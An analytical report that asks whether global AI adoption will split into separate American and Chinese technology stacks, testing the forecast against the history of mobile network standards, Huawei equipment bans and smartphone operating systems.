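# Will Global AI Adoption Split into an American and a Chinese Technology Stack?

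## The forecast of two AI stacks and how to test it

American and Chinese companies make most of the world's leading AI models and own most of the computers that run them. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15. Organisations elsewhere buy, rent or download much of their AI from one of the two countries. Many analysts expect this trade to split into two systems, one American and one Chinese, that a buyer cannot easily combine.

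The two-stack forecast is that global AI adoption will split into an American and a Chinese technology stack. An AI stack is the layers an AI service needs: chips, cloud, model and application. The forecast matters most for third countries, those other than the United States and China, because the two home markets are already largely separate.

### One question, four layers

When a pharmacist in Nairobi asks a chatbot about two medicines, the program on her phone is the application. It adds its own instructions to her question and sends the text to a model, a very large file of numbers (called parameters or weights) that a developer has set by training on text. The model computes an answer one token at a time. A token is a unit of text about as long as a short word, and suppliers measure and bill usage in tokens. The model usually runs on a computer owned by a cloud company, which rents out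 machines in its data centres, receives the question and sends back the answer. Specialised chips in those machines do the arithmetic.

Other analysts divide the stack differently. CSET cites a popular "five-layer cake" that starts with energy, and adds talent, capital and research around it. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also includes the vehicles, sensors and other devices that models will increasingly run. The four-layer version is enough for asking which parts fit together, but data rules, export controls and procurement conditions apply across all the layers and can forbid a combination that works technically.

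The four layers don't technically have to come from the same country. The pharmacist's application could come from a Kenyan start-up, the model from Alibaba, the cloud from Amazon and the chips from Nvidia. A single system that combines American and Chinese layers is a hybrid stack. Mixed adoption means that one country or organisation uses both American and Chinese AI, even in separate systems. A ministry that uses ChatGPT in one office and DeepSeek's own chatbot in another has mixed adoption but no hybrid stack.

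How freely a user can combine layers depends a good deal on how the developer releases the model. Users can access a closed model, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, only through the developer's service or a licensed cloud provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. A closed model can later become open-weight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month.

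*How CEOs Can Navigate the New Geopolitics of GenAI* (Lang, Zhukov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes open weights from full open source, which also requires releasing the training code and training data. Few developers release these. A user with only the weights can adapt the model but cannot recreate it from scratch. Running it also takes skilled staff and computing power, so many firms still prefer to rent access to a model.

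Adapting a model or training it further produces a derivative, and derivatives make it hard to count models by nationality. The same 2024 article gives several examples. Abacus AI, a San Francisco company, released a model adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese start-up 01.AI built its Yi models on Llama, from the American company Meta. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority built the largest versions of its Arabic model, ALLaM, on Llama 2. One could reasonably count ALLaM as Saudi because of its owner or as American because of the model it was built on.

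### BCG's forecast

The 2024 article, from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), predicted that supply would spread beyond the two superpowers to the European Union, the Gulf, Japan and South Korea, and advised chief executives to hold a portfolio of models. Eighteen months later BCG published the fullest statement of the two-stack forecast. *The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026) says that countries and companies could still "mix and match" across the two stacks in 2024, but predicts that neutrality will soon become harder to sustain.

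The argument for two stacks starts with government policy. The US government promotes exports of chips, cloud services, models and software as a package. China requires state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, and large Chinese firms such as ByteDance have been unable to deploy high-end Nvidia chips even when Washington permits the sale.

Engineering decisions then follow policy. In April 2026 DeepSeek released its V4 model, which it had optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips but trained at least partly on Nvidia's. Software written for one company's chips mostly has to be rewritten for the other's. If American and Chinese laboratories keep optimising their models for their own country's chips, switching between the two stacks will become harder, even where no law prevents it.

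Price and existing ties also push countries toward a single stack. In May 2026 the leading Chinese model cost $1.71 per million tokens, against $11.25 for the leading American one, and China is the main trading partner of 78 countries in the Global South. A government that already relies on Chinese lenders and port operators may find a cheap Chinese model on cheap Chinese chips easiest to buy. Meanwhile, both superpowers press third countries to pick a side. Together, these pressures lead countries to choose "at the level of end-to-end stacks rather than layer-by-layer", as Lang and colleagues put it. This is called bundling, where a choice at one layer determines the choices at the others.

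The argument is coherent and each step is plausible, but it is a forecast from a firm that sells advice on this kind of risk, and it offers little evidence about what third countries do. The study's 19 indicators, such as venture capital, patents, electricity prices and data centres, measure the capacity to supply AI. None of them measures which models a bank in Jakarta uses, or who makes the chips they run on.

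According to the forecast, companies outside the United States and China also keep more room to mix the two stacks, the technical difficulties are manageable "for now", and open-weight models may still move between stacks. India is large enough to avoid choosing, at least for now. The forecast gives no dates for any of this, so continued mixing in late 2026 cannot by itself refute it.

BCG's practical advice fits a little awkwardly with the forecast of two stacks. *The Great Divide* recommends pairing an American closed model with an open-weight one that the company hosts itself, and designing applications so that the model can be replaced. Three months earlier, Lang, Langione and colleagues (2026), in *For Most Countries, AI Sovereignty Is an Illusion. Resilience Is Real*, had urged governments to keep several vendors available under domestic rules. When IT-Online, a South African news site,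 reported on the forecast, BCG's partner in Johannesburg described the decision facing local firms as a matter of economics and risk management. The advice and the forecast can be read as consistent, since clients who expect to lose the option of mixing stacks should use it while they can. Lang and colleagues say as much, and concede that some of their principles would break down entirely in a fully divided world. But if enough clients follow such advice, they will also produce the mixing that is forecast to fade.

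### Three claims in one

The idea predates today's chatbots. In September 2018 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted that the internet would split into one part led by China and another led by the United States, as Fox Business reported in *Eric Schmidt, ex-Google CEO, sees US, China internet split*. The New York Times's editorial board replied that he had overlooked Europe, whose regulation was creating a third sphere, according to *How the internet will split in three*, a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

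That same year, the investor Kai-Fu Lee applied the idea to AI, saying that some countries might have no choice but to become "a vassal state to the U.S. or China". CNAS's *Vassals vs. Rivals* (2023) revisits this line. In September 2019, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the General Assembly of a "Great Fracture" into two worlds, each with its own currency, trade rules, and internet and AI capacities.

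Part of Schmidt's prediction was already true when he made it. China had been filtering web traffic since the 1990s, as GZERO Media (2018) pointed out at the time, so the internet had split geographically long before. It was still unclear whether other countries would be confined to one side. The two-stack forecast is ambiguous in the same way, so it helps to separate three claims that are usually made together.

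One part of the forecast is that the two home markets are separate, which is largely true. *The Great Divide* describes top models from each country as either unavailable in the other or under growing political scrutiny there, and foreign cloud companies have a negligible share in both. Apple works with Alibaba for its AI features in China and with OpenAI elsewhere. But the separation is stricter for services than for model weights. Richard Gray and Michael Gary, in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, note that Airbnb relies on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and that a growing number of American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They even call the two stacks complementary.

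Another claim is that third countries will have to choose between the two stacks. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their digital infrastructure* (2025) describes Washington as signalling an urgent, binary choice, but in the same passage observes that many states have hedged between great powers for decades and see no obvious reason to stop. Pressure from Washington and Beijing therefore doesn't show that other countries will pick a side, and the claim has to be tested against what those countries do.

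The last claim is that the layers will come as bundles. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute gives the starkest version in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*. He pictures Chinese models on Chinese infrastructure, built by Chinese firms under Chinese standards, with the customer slowly growing dependent on the whole bundle.

Choosing and bundling can each happen without the other. A government could commit to American chips but let its companies use Chinese models freely, which is a choice without a bundle. A multinational could buy both complete stacks and use them side by side, so it would have bundles without having chosen between them. The strong form of the forecast requires both claims to be true of the same users.

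### Rival readings

CSET observes that real AI stacks are hybrid. States seek control over some layers and depend on foreigners for others, which CSET calls "partial sovereignty". This is weaker evidence against the two-stack forecast than its frequent use for that purpose suggests, because the false binary CSET criticises is between full self-sufficiency and full openness, not between America and China. India, one of its cases, combines its own language models with American clouds and chips, and would fit comfortably inside an American bloc. Singapore is stronger evidence against the forecast, because it uses both Google's and Alibaba's cloud businesses. CSET also reports that the Chinese firm Zhipu markets models bundled with on-site hardware to foreign governments, which favours the forecast.

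A September 2026 commentary in Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, expects AI to split in hardware while software continues to spread between the two sides. Officials can count chips and stop them at a border, but they cannot recall model weights that people around the world have already downloaded, and they cannot easily detect distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The commentary considers such a partial split bad for both sides, since everyone would pay for duplicate infrastructure without becoming more secure. On this view, the rival coalitions, the US-led Pax Silica on AI supply chains and China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), can divide some layers of the stack but not others.

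BCG and the Caixin commentary agree about chips but disagree about whether the hardware split will spread to models. If Chinese laboratories tune their models so closely to Huawei's chips that the weights run badly on Nvidia's, freely available weights will no longer be much use to someone with an American data centre, and the model layer will split too. If the weights keep running well on both, models can still move between the two stacks, provided the laboratories keep publishing them, which no outside government can make them do.

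Colin Kahl, a Stanford political scientist and former Pentagon official, made a third argument in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. The article describes one race breaking up into many, with each country able to lead in some of them. American firms would keep the best services and the most computing power, while Chinese firms would spread slightly weaker, cheaper models around the world and build AI into machines and factories. Kahl calls the likely outcome "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". Half a year earlier, Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* had identified five races, including one to shape the global technology ecosystem.

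Kahl uses "bipolarity" to describe who leads in AI, which leaves open what customers buy. If one country is better at some layers and the other is cheaper at others, customers have good reason to buy from both. His account is therefore compatible with a lot of mixing as well as with two separate camps, though he does warn of a more divided landscape.

Two further accounts give third countries a more active role. In *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) argues that almost no state can own every layer of the stack and that the real choice is between forms of "managed dependency". He considers this tolerable because open models have kept catching up with the best closed ones within months, though he trusts that pattern only for now. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) goes further, arguing that capable states can gain influence as intermediaries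 by running trusted audits and certification, because neither superpower can verify the other's AI capabilities or promises.

### Four tests

The forecast has no date and several hedges, so testing it requires observable consequences. Four follow from the argument above: users stay with one side, layers come bundled, switching costs rise, and rules follow the supplier's nationality. The strong version of the two-stack forecast requires all four in most third countries. If chips met these tests but models did not, the outcome would be closer to the Caixin picture.

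**Exclusivity.** If third countries have to choose, users who adopt one side's AI should drop the other's, and their use should become more one-sided over time. It would count against the forecast if the same users kept returning to both, month after month, depending on task and price. National averages can mislead, because a country whose use is half American and half Chinese might be full of firms that mix the two, or might have two groups of firms that each use only one. Only records at the level of the user or firm can distinguish these cases. A low Chinese share doesn't prove exclusivity either, because people may prefer the American product.

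One test of the forecast is whether buyers get their chips, cloud and models as a package. If they do, an observer who knows whose chips or cloud a buyer uses should be able to guess whose model it runs. Chinese models abroad would appear mainly on Chinese clouds and Chinese chips, and it would be strong evidence against the forecast if they routinely ran on Nvidia chips in American-owned data centres. The test should look at what customers install, because both countries now offer packages and the mere offer of one is weak evidence. Results may differ between the two sides, since a closed American model already ties its user to particular clouds, while an open-weight Chinese model lets the user choose.

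**Switching costs** are the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier. The forecast gains support if moving between an American and a Chinese supplier takes more work each year, or if firms keep a more expensive or weaker product because leaving would cost too much. It loses support if firms move tasks between American and Chinese suppliers quickly and cheaply, for instance through model routing, which sends each task to a different model according to difficulty and price. The relevant figure is the extra cost of switching between countries, because moving from one American supplier to another can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to geopolitics.

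If AI splits into two stacks, a user's access and obligations would depend on the supplier's home country. Access already depended on it once, in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to a newly released model, and the company briefly had to withdraw it from all customers. More cases like this would support the forecast, as would Chinese technical standards spreading along with Chinese equipment.

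Contrary evidence would be rules that depend on where AI is used. In 2018 India's central bank required companies to store payments data in the country, and global providers expanded there to comply. Open weights strengthen local control because, as CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* puts it, they can run "in your own jurisdiction", where the developer's government cannot switch them off. But in a Carnegie Endowment interview in November 2025, Kahl worried about "Chinese AI models with CCP characteristics", meaning models that have absorbed certain values in training. A downloaded model can bring those values into a country where foreign regulators have no authority, and the user would have to test the model to find them.

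## What happened with mobile networks and operating systems

Mobile telephony has already gone through much of what the two-stack forecast predicts for AI. Rival groups of engineers built incompatible standards, China developed one of its own, Western governments banned Chinese equipment, and an American export order cut a Chinese phone maker off from American software. The results differ widely between layers of the stack. The economics of standards, a field that began in the 1980s, partly explains them.

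### Why users stay or move

A product has network effects if each user benefits when more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. A telephone has direct effects because it is more useful when there are more people to call. A computer has indirect effects because a machine with many owners attracts more software, which makes it a better purchase for the next owner.

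In their model, a buyer gains r + v(y) − p from a product, where r is what the product is worth on its own, v(y) is the value of belonging to a network that the buyer expects to have y users, and p is the price. If two brands are compatible, their customers form one network, so a buyer loses no network value by choosing the smaller brand. If they are incompatible, each brand's network includes only its own customers.

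In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers choose based on how large they expect each network to become. If everyone expects one seller to dominate, buyers will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. The same costs and tastes can therefore produce a market with one seller or several. Each extra user in the model also adds less value than the one before, and eventually almost none, so two incompatible networks can coexist more easily once both are very large.

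Switching costs are another reason to stay put. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces them to investments that are specific to one seller and that a customer would have to make again with a new one, such as learning a program. Gandal, in a survey for the Oxford Review of Economic Policy, splits a user's benefit much as Katz and Shapiro do, into a stand-alone part and a network part. If the stand-alone part can differ between products, and moving costs something, a user moves from product A to product B when

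quality gain + network gain − price difference > switching cost

Each term compares B with A, in money and over the same period. The price difference is B's price minus A's, so it is negative when B is cheaper.

Suppose a firm pays $100,000 over three years for product A and could have B for $60,000. B is slightly weaker, which would cost the firm $10,000 in extra work, and fewer engineers know it, which would cost another $10,000. B's price is $40,000 lower, so the firm would be $20,000 better off with B before switching costs. If switching costs $5,000, the firm switches. If it costs $50,000, the firm stays with a product it would not choose if it were starting fresh, and B's supplier would have to cut its price below $30,000 to change that.

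Expectations can reverse that answer. Suppose the firm expects most other users to move too, so that B's pool of engineers becomes worth $30,000 more than A's. The left side rises to $60,000, and the firm moves despite the $50,000 cost. A supplier, or a government backing one, therefore benefits from persuading buyers that the supplier has already won. Buyers should discount such announcements for that reason.

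*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how a market can settle on one technology more or less by accident. In its model, each technology improves as more people adopt it, so a chance early lead attracts more adopters and grows. The winner need not be the best technology, and taxes or subsidies do not easily dislodge it. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, uses railway gauges as an illustration, since a gauge is worth more to a railway when connecting lines use it too.

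Economists disagree about how often this happens. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the history of the usual example, the QWERTY keyboard, and the importance of network effects in general. Klemperer considers their general doubt a minority view, but he also describes a "fat-cat" effect that works against lock-in. A supplier that charges everyone the same price and has many locked-in customers earns more by keeping the price high than by chasing new customers. Large market shares therefore tend to shrink, because a cheaper entrant can sell to buyers who have not chosen yet, and third countries have a great many such buyers.

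Engineers can also join systems that were designed separately. Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn called the devices that do this gateway technologies, a definition that Berg takes up in a discussion of technical standards. Their case was the rotary converter, patented in 1887, which turned direct current into alternating current and back, so a power company could keep its old equipment and connect it to a new network. David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, link the converter to the spread of alternating current and the displacement of direct current in the United States between 1890 and 1910. A gateway makes it cheaper either to keep both systems or to abandon one gradually.

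Users can manage without a gateway by adopting several incompatible systems at once, which *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) calls multi-homing. For example, shops accept several payment cards, and game studios release the same title for several consoles. Suppliers sometimes resist compatibility. When Atari built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo's games, Nintendo blocked it by asserting its rights over an encryption chip in each new game.

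Farrell and Simcoe also report Thomas Eisenmann's prediction that a single platform leader is most likely to emerge where network effects are strong relative to the demand for variety, where using several platforms at once (multi-homing) is expensive, and where a new platform costs a lot to create.

### Rival radio standards merged

In September 1987, before they had digital networks, operators from 13 European countries signed an agreement to introduce a digital standard called GSM. The first commercial GSM service opened in Finland in July 1991. GSM divides a radio channel into time slots and gives each call its own slot. The American company Qualcomm developed a rival system, CDMA, in which many calls share one wide channel and each call has its own code.

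An American industry body adopted Qualcomm's CDMA system as a standard in 1993, and South Korea chose it for its national networks. The US regulator let carriers choose their own standard. Verizon and Sprint used CDMA, while AT&T and T-Mobile settled on GSM, so a phone bought from one carrier often didn't work on another's network.

Farrell and Simcoe describe the result as a stalemate between two technologies, each with a significant share of the world market. By the late 2000s, however, GSM and its direct successor served more than four-fifths of the world's mobile subscribers, while the CDMA family served little more than a tenth. The split did not follow alliances. The United States and China each had both kinds of network, and China Mobile ran the largest GSM network in the world.

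China's own standard came with the third generation of networks (3G). The state-owned company Datang developed TD-SCDMA with help from Siemens, and the International Telecommunication Union accepted it as one of several 3G standards in 2000. In January 2009 the Chinese government assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, but gave the two smaller operators foreign-developed standards, W-CDMA for China Unicom and CDMA2000 for China Telecom.

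TD-SCDMA had close to a quarter of a billion subscribers in China at its peak in 2014, but it got little further than trials abroad. Foreign operators already had GSM networks that they could upgrade to W-CDMA, which offered far more handsets, roaming partners and suppliers. In terms of the inequality, foreign buyers of TD-SCDMA faced a network loss and a high switching cost, with no gain in quality to offset them. Handset supply was a problem even in China. Apple did not sell an iPhone through China Mobile until January 2014, five years after China issued the licences.

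The two main camps then moved to a common standard. Verizon, the largest American CDMA operator, announced in November 2007 that it would adopt LTE, the fourth-generation standard that had grown out of the GSM family. A year later Qualcomm stopped work on its own successor to CDMA. The first commercial LTE service opened in Stockholm and Oslo in December 2009. Ericsson built the Stockholm network and Huawei built the one in Oslo.

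Moving to LTE cost Verizon less than switching standards mid-generation would have. Every operator had to buy new radios for 4G whichever standard it chose, which removed much of the cost of switching, so operators chose the standard with the larger network. Phones with chips for both GSM and CDMA, such as the iPhone 4S of 2011, then worked on both kinds of older network while operators phased them out.

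LTE also gave China a better route abroad than its national standard, TD-SCDMA, had. The LTE specification has one version that sends and receives on separate frequencies and another that alternates between sending and receiving on a single frequency. China Mobile backed the single-frequency version, which suited its spectrum and its experience with TD-SCDMA. Operators in India, Japan and the United States used it too. Because this version was part of the common standard, foreign operators could adopt it and still share handsets and chips with other LTE operators.

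5G had only one serious candidate standard. 3GPP, the international partnership that had specified LTE, approved the first 5G radio specifications in December 2017, with Chinese, American, European, Korean and Japanese companies taking part. South Korean and American carriers launched 5G services in April 2019, and Chinese carriers followed in November. The United States and China launched the same standard even though they were by then in a trade war.

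Countries still differ in the radio frequencies they choose for mobile networks. China has assigned the upper part of the 6 GHz band to mobile networks, while the United States has given the whole band to Wi-Fi. According to Rhodium Group, Brazil, India and countries across the EU signalled in 2025 that they would follow China's choice, whereas Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia followed the United States. This could give Chinese equipment makers an advantage in 6G. However, the split does not closely match political alliances, and equipment for both groups is still built to the same basic standards.

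### The equipment market split by law

A common standard let operators choose among suppliers, but it did not stop governments from excluding some of them. Five companies took 96 per cent of radio network sales in the first half of 2026: Huawei and ZTE of China, Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea, according to Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell'Oro Group*. The United States has no large supplier of radio network equipment.

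Across telecom equipment as a whole, including fibre, routers and the core systems that manage a network, the market shares depend heavily on what one leaves out. Kizhakedath, in *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*, gives estimates by the research firm Dell'Oro for the first half of 2025:

| Supplier | Worldwide | Outside China | Outside North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 31% | 21% | 40% |
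| Nokia | 13% | 17% | 12% |
| Ericsson | 12% | 16% | 9% |
| ZTE | 10% | 4% | 14% |

Commentators often quote the last column, but it includes China, which raises Huawei's share. If Huawei sells almost nothing in North America, the table implies that North America makes up between a fifth and a quarter of the world market. Signal Integrity Journal's *Cloud providers boost total telecom in 2025* (2026) puts China and North America together at slightly more than half. Out of every $100 spent worldwide, then, operators outside China spend about $72, of which Huawei receives about $15. Nearly all of that $15 comes from the $49 or so spent outside both China and North America. Huawei's share there is roughly 30 per cent, which is a strong lead but far too small to make those markets a Chinese bloc.

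Chinese companies are stronger in 5G radio equipment. Rhodium Group finds that Huawei and ZTE have made roughly half of all sales outside China and the G7 countries since 2018. IEEE ComSoc's *Omdia on resurgence of Huawei* (2025) reports that the research firm Omdia ranked Huawei first for radio networks in three of the world's five regions.

Bans in some countries have not stopped Huawei's growth. Dell'Oro estimates that Huawei held a record 41 per cent of the telecom equipment market outside North America in 2025 and ranked first in all six equipment categories. In the first half of 2026 it gained share outside China, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three percentage points, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026). Part of that shift reflects which suppliers sell the optical and routing equipment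 that AI data centres need. Dell'Oro's analysts attribute Huawei's position to heavy research spending, a full product range and a decision to concentrate on markets where it is allowed to compete. TelecomTV's *Huawei still the one to catch in global telco tech sector* reports that network executives rate Huawei's technology very highly and usually want the company as a supplier where rules permit, though they may not say so on the record.

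Huawei also had a protected home market. Rhodium Group reports that Beijing told Chinese operators to reserve at least 70 per cent of their 4G purchases and more than 90 per cent of their 5G purchases for Huawei and ZTE. China now has a billion 5G subscribers, more than the G7 countries and their close partners combined. But the three big Chinese operators plan to raise spending on computing by 40 per cent in 2026 and cut spending on connectivity by 24 per cent, which makes foreign sales more important to Huawei.

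The US government put Huawei on its export blacklist in May 2019 and barred federal subsidies from paying for its equipment. Congress at first provided $1.9 billion to help small, mostly rural carriers replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. The carriers' approved costs came to almost $5 billion, and Congress added about $3 billion in December 2024, more than four years after it ordered the replacement.

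In July 2020, the British government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Removal was harder because early 5G networks relied on the operator's existing 4G equipment to set up each connection. The two generations generally had to come from the same supplier, so removing Huawei's 5G equipment often meant removing its 4G equipment too.

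Elsewhere in Europe the rules are softer and vary by country. Sweden ordered its operators to remove Huawei and ZTE from 5G by the start of 2025. Germany agreed with its operators in 2024 that they would remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. In the radio network, they only have to replace critical management software, by the end of 2029, so Huawei's antennas can stay.

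In January 2026 the European Commission tried to end this unevenness by proposing a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act to reduce reliance on "high-risk" suppliers, after years of frustration over voluntary 5G measures from 2020 (Euronews, 2026). Once the EU published a list of these suppliers, mobile operators would have 36 months to phase out key components from them, according to TelecomLead's *EU Plans Phase-Out of High-Risk Tech Suppliers in Critical Sectors*. The Commission's *Cybersecurity package* adds that certification bodies could no longer certify those suppliers' mobile network products. The proposal also covers data centres and cloud services, so it concerns AI more directly than the older rules did.

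Several member states questioned whether the EU has the legal power to do this, according to the law firm Jones Day's briefing *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). The chief executives of 17 European operators warned that removal would drain the funds for 5G and 6G. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the matter, featured their statement prominently in *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), but the operators' complaint about cost is plausible given the British and American costs.

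By the end of November, the member states had reportedly dropped the clause that would have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. It could have applied to any non-EU country (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). The clause would have been a clear case of rules based on a supplier's nationality. Restrictions on individual suppliers have survived so far, and Huawei and other Chinese makers would still face limits in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

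Outside the United States and its closest allies, operators usually buy from several suppliers. Brazil let Huawei into its commercial 5G networks and ordered a separate, more restricted network for the federal government. Malaysia built its first 5G network with Ericsson, and the company building the second turned to Huawei and ZTE. German operators have long combined Huawei with Ericsson or Nokia.

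Operators can mix suppliers because 3GPP standardises the connections between phones and radio stations, and between radio stations and the core of the network. The standards are looser inside the station, so the antenna unit and the computer that controls it mostly have to come from one supplier. Operators therefore tend to mix by region, with Huawei in one part of the country and Nokia in another. This keeps suppliers competing and gives the operator an alternative if one of them fails or falls under sanctions.

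India is the main counterexample among large third countries. It never banned Huawei and ZTE outright, but its approval rules have kept them out of 5G, and Rhodium Group describes it as increasingly aligned with non-Chinese suppliers. India's border conflict with China explains more of this than American pressure does. A third country can therefore choose a side for its own reasons, without the two superpowers forcing it to.

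### American software on Chinese phones

Phone operating systems have strong indirect network effects. Users want the system with the most apps, and developers write for the system with the most users. Symbian, the system Nokia used, ran on nearly two-thirds of the smartphones sold worldwide in 2007, so on a simple reading of Arthur it should have won. But by 2010 its share was below two-fifths, and in February 2011 Nokia announced that it would replace Symbian with Microsoft's Windows Phone.

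A month later, Farrell and Simcoe listed Symbian among the rare cases of a dominant platform losing its position. They cite Timothy Bresnahan's explanation that a rival seldom beats a platform leader head-on, but a disruptive change in a neighbouring layer can open the market. For phones, that change was the touchscreen, together with mobile internet access and the app store. Old Symbian apps were of little use on the new kind of phone, so Symbian's large user base protected it less than it seemed to. People also replaced their phones every two or three years, and each replacement was a fairly easy chance to switch.

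By the time Microsoft had made Windows Phone a good product, developers were already writing for iOS and Android, and Microsoft could not attract enough of them even with its money and Nokia's factories. The market settled on two American systems. Google's Android now runs on about seven in ten smartphones worldwide, and Apple's iOS runs on nearly all the rest. Two systems survived rather than one in large part because developers write apps for both.

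Android phones sold in mainland China share a basic operating system with those sold elsewhere but use different services. Google publishes the basic Android system as open-source code, but manufacturers must license its app store, maps, payments and notification service as a separate, closed package. Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010, and its app store has never operated there properly. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and others therefore combine open-source Android with their own or other Chinese services at home, and install Google's package on the phones they sell abroad. An app written for one version usually runs on the other after modest changes, unless it depends heavily on Google's services.

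These exports are probably the largest hybrid of American and Chinese consumer technology. Chinese brands sell most of the smartphones in India, and Transsion, a Shenzhen company whose brands include Tecno and Infinix, sells about half of those in Africa. A typical phone in Lagos or Lahore is designed and assembled by a Chinese company and has a processor from Taiwan, China or the United States, an American operating system and app store, and a mix of local, American and Chinese apps. Manufacturers combined the cheapest good hardware with the software that had the most apps, so buyers did not have to choose a bloc.

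Huawei's experience shows how such a hybrid can fail. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on an export blacklist, which stopped Google from supplying its services for new Huawei phones. Huawei kept the open part of Android, which no government could withdraw, and built its own app store. This was not enough outside China, where customers expected Google's apps. Huawei's worldwide shipments fell from about 240 million phones in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021. Part of the fall came from a 2020 American rule that cut off its supply of advanced chips and from its sale of the Honor brand that November, but the loss of Google's services had already damaged foreign sales.

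Huawei responded with HarmonyOS, which it announced in August 2019 and brought to phones in 2021. Early versions still ran Android apps. The version it released in October 2024 did not, so developers had to write new apps for it. In early 2024 HarmonyOS overtook iOS in China with about 17 per cent of smartphone sales. Its worldwide share was around 4 per cent, nearly all of it in China. Through 2025 Huawei sold the Android-free version almost entirely in China.

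HarmonyOS is the closest thing phones have to a separate Chinese stack. As with TD-SCDMA, a very large home market and official encouragement were enough to sustain it, but they gave foreign users no reason to adopt it.

### Why the outcomes differ

In the markets that converged, users everywhere had strong reasons to want the same thing. A traveller wants her phone to work abroad, and a small country wants handsets that are made in the hundreds of millions. These pressures grew with each generation of radio standards, and each generation also gave operators a chance to switch, since they had to buy new equipment anyway. Eisenmann's conditions fit reasonably well: network effects were strong, running two incompatible networks was expensive, and so was developing a new standard. The winner, however, was a shared standard that both sides contributed to, rather than a single company.

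Government intervention produced the clearest splits. Chinese purchase quotas and American and British bans divided equipment sales, even though these countries all used the same 5G standard. The split in phones came mostly from Google's absence from China and the blacklisting of Huawei. Network effects then kept these divisions in place or limited them, depending on where the users were. Where governments did not intervene, operators and phone makers mostly mixed Chinese and Western technology.

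Buyers could keep combining products from different suppliers only where the products shared an agreed interface and no government with power over one of the suppliers objected. Brazil's operators could combine Nokia and Huawei equipment because 3GPP had standardised the interfaces between them. Huawei could combine its phones with Google's services until the US government intervened, after which technical compatibility was not enough.

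None of these cases split third countries into two full blocs. 5G equipment came closest, with rich US allies largely moving away from Huawei while many poorer countries buy from it. But Huawei's customers tend to buy from its competitors too, and they connect American and Chinese phones to the same masts. This is evidence against a general rule that geopolitical rivalry divides technology into two bundles. However, US-China relations were better for much of this period, and there was never an American telecom equipment champion whose products Washington could promote as a full package.

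### Where AI is different

Mobile networks are slow to replace because crews have to climb masts and dig up roads to build them. The equipment stays in service for a decade or so, and the standard can last much longer. Some operators still run GSM 35 years after the first GSM service began. AI models are easier to replace because they are files. A company can copy one at almost no cost, run it beside another for a week and delete whichever does worse. Rhodium Group concludes that "switching model providers is far easier than replacing hardware", and notes that many companies already run several models in parallel.

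Network effects are also weaker. A chatbot user loses nothing if a colleague uses a different chatbot, whereas a GSM subscriber lost something when friends abroad used CDMA. The remaining network effects are indirect, because a popular model attracts more tools, tutorials and engineers who know how it behaves. Many of those tools, however, work with any model. DeepSeek and several other suppliers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a developer can often change supplier by editing an address, an access key and a model name. The shared format is a gateway technology in David and Bunn's sense. By Katz and Shapiro's reasoning, the relevant network for such tools is all users of compatible models, so the size of any one supplier matters much less.

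For a bank that uses AI to summarise documents, the quality and price terms dominate the inequality. The network term is small, and the switching cost is mainly the work of rewriting instructions and checking that the new model does the job. A model would be harder to replace if it acted on the bank's behalf, with access to its accounts and a memory of past cases, or if a regulator had taken a year to approve it. AI could come to resemble an operating system in these uses, but for most current uses the phone handset is a better comparison.

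Low switching costs favour mixing, but they also make bans cheaper. Europe has spent six years arguing over Huawei partly because removing its equipment costs operators billions. A government that ordered its companies to drop Chinese or American models would face a much smaller bill and probably weaker lobbying. Telecom history may therefore lead us to underestimate how quickly the model layer could split if governments decided to split it, though such a split would also be easy to reverse.

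The comparison with mobile networks fits chips and data centres better than the software that runs on them. Data centres take years to plan, need power and cooling, and tie their owners to the software written for a particular chip. A country that fills them with Nvidia's or Huawei's chips is making a choice closer to the one operators made about 4G. The phone market suggests that this choice need not determine which AI models and applications the country uses, since phones from Tecno, a Chinese brand, run Google's software without difficulty. It would limit those options more if developers wrote models that performed well on only one country's chips.

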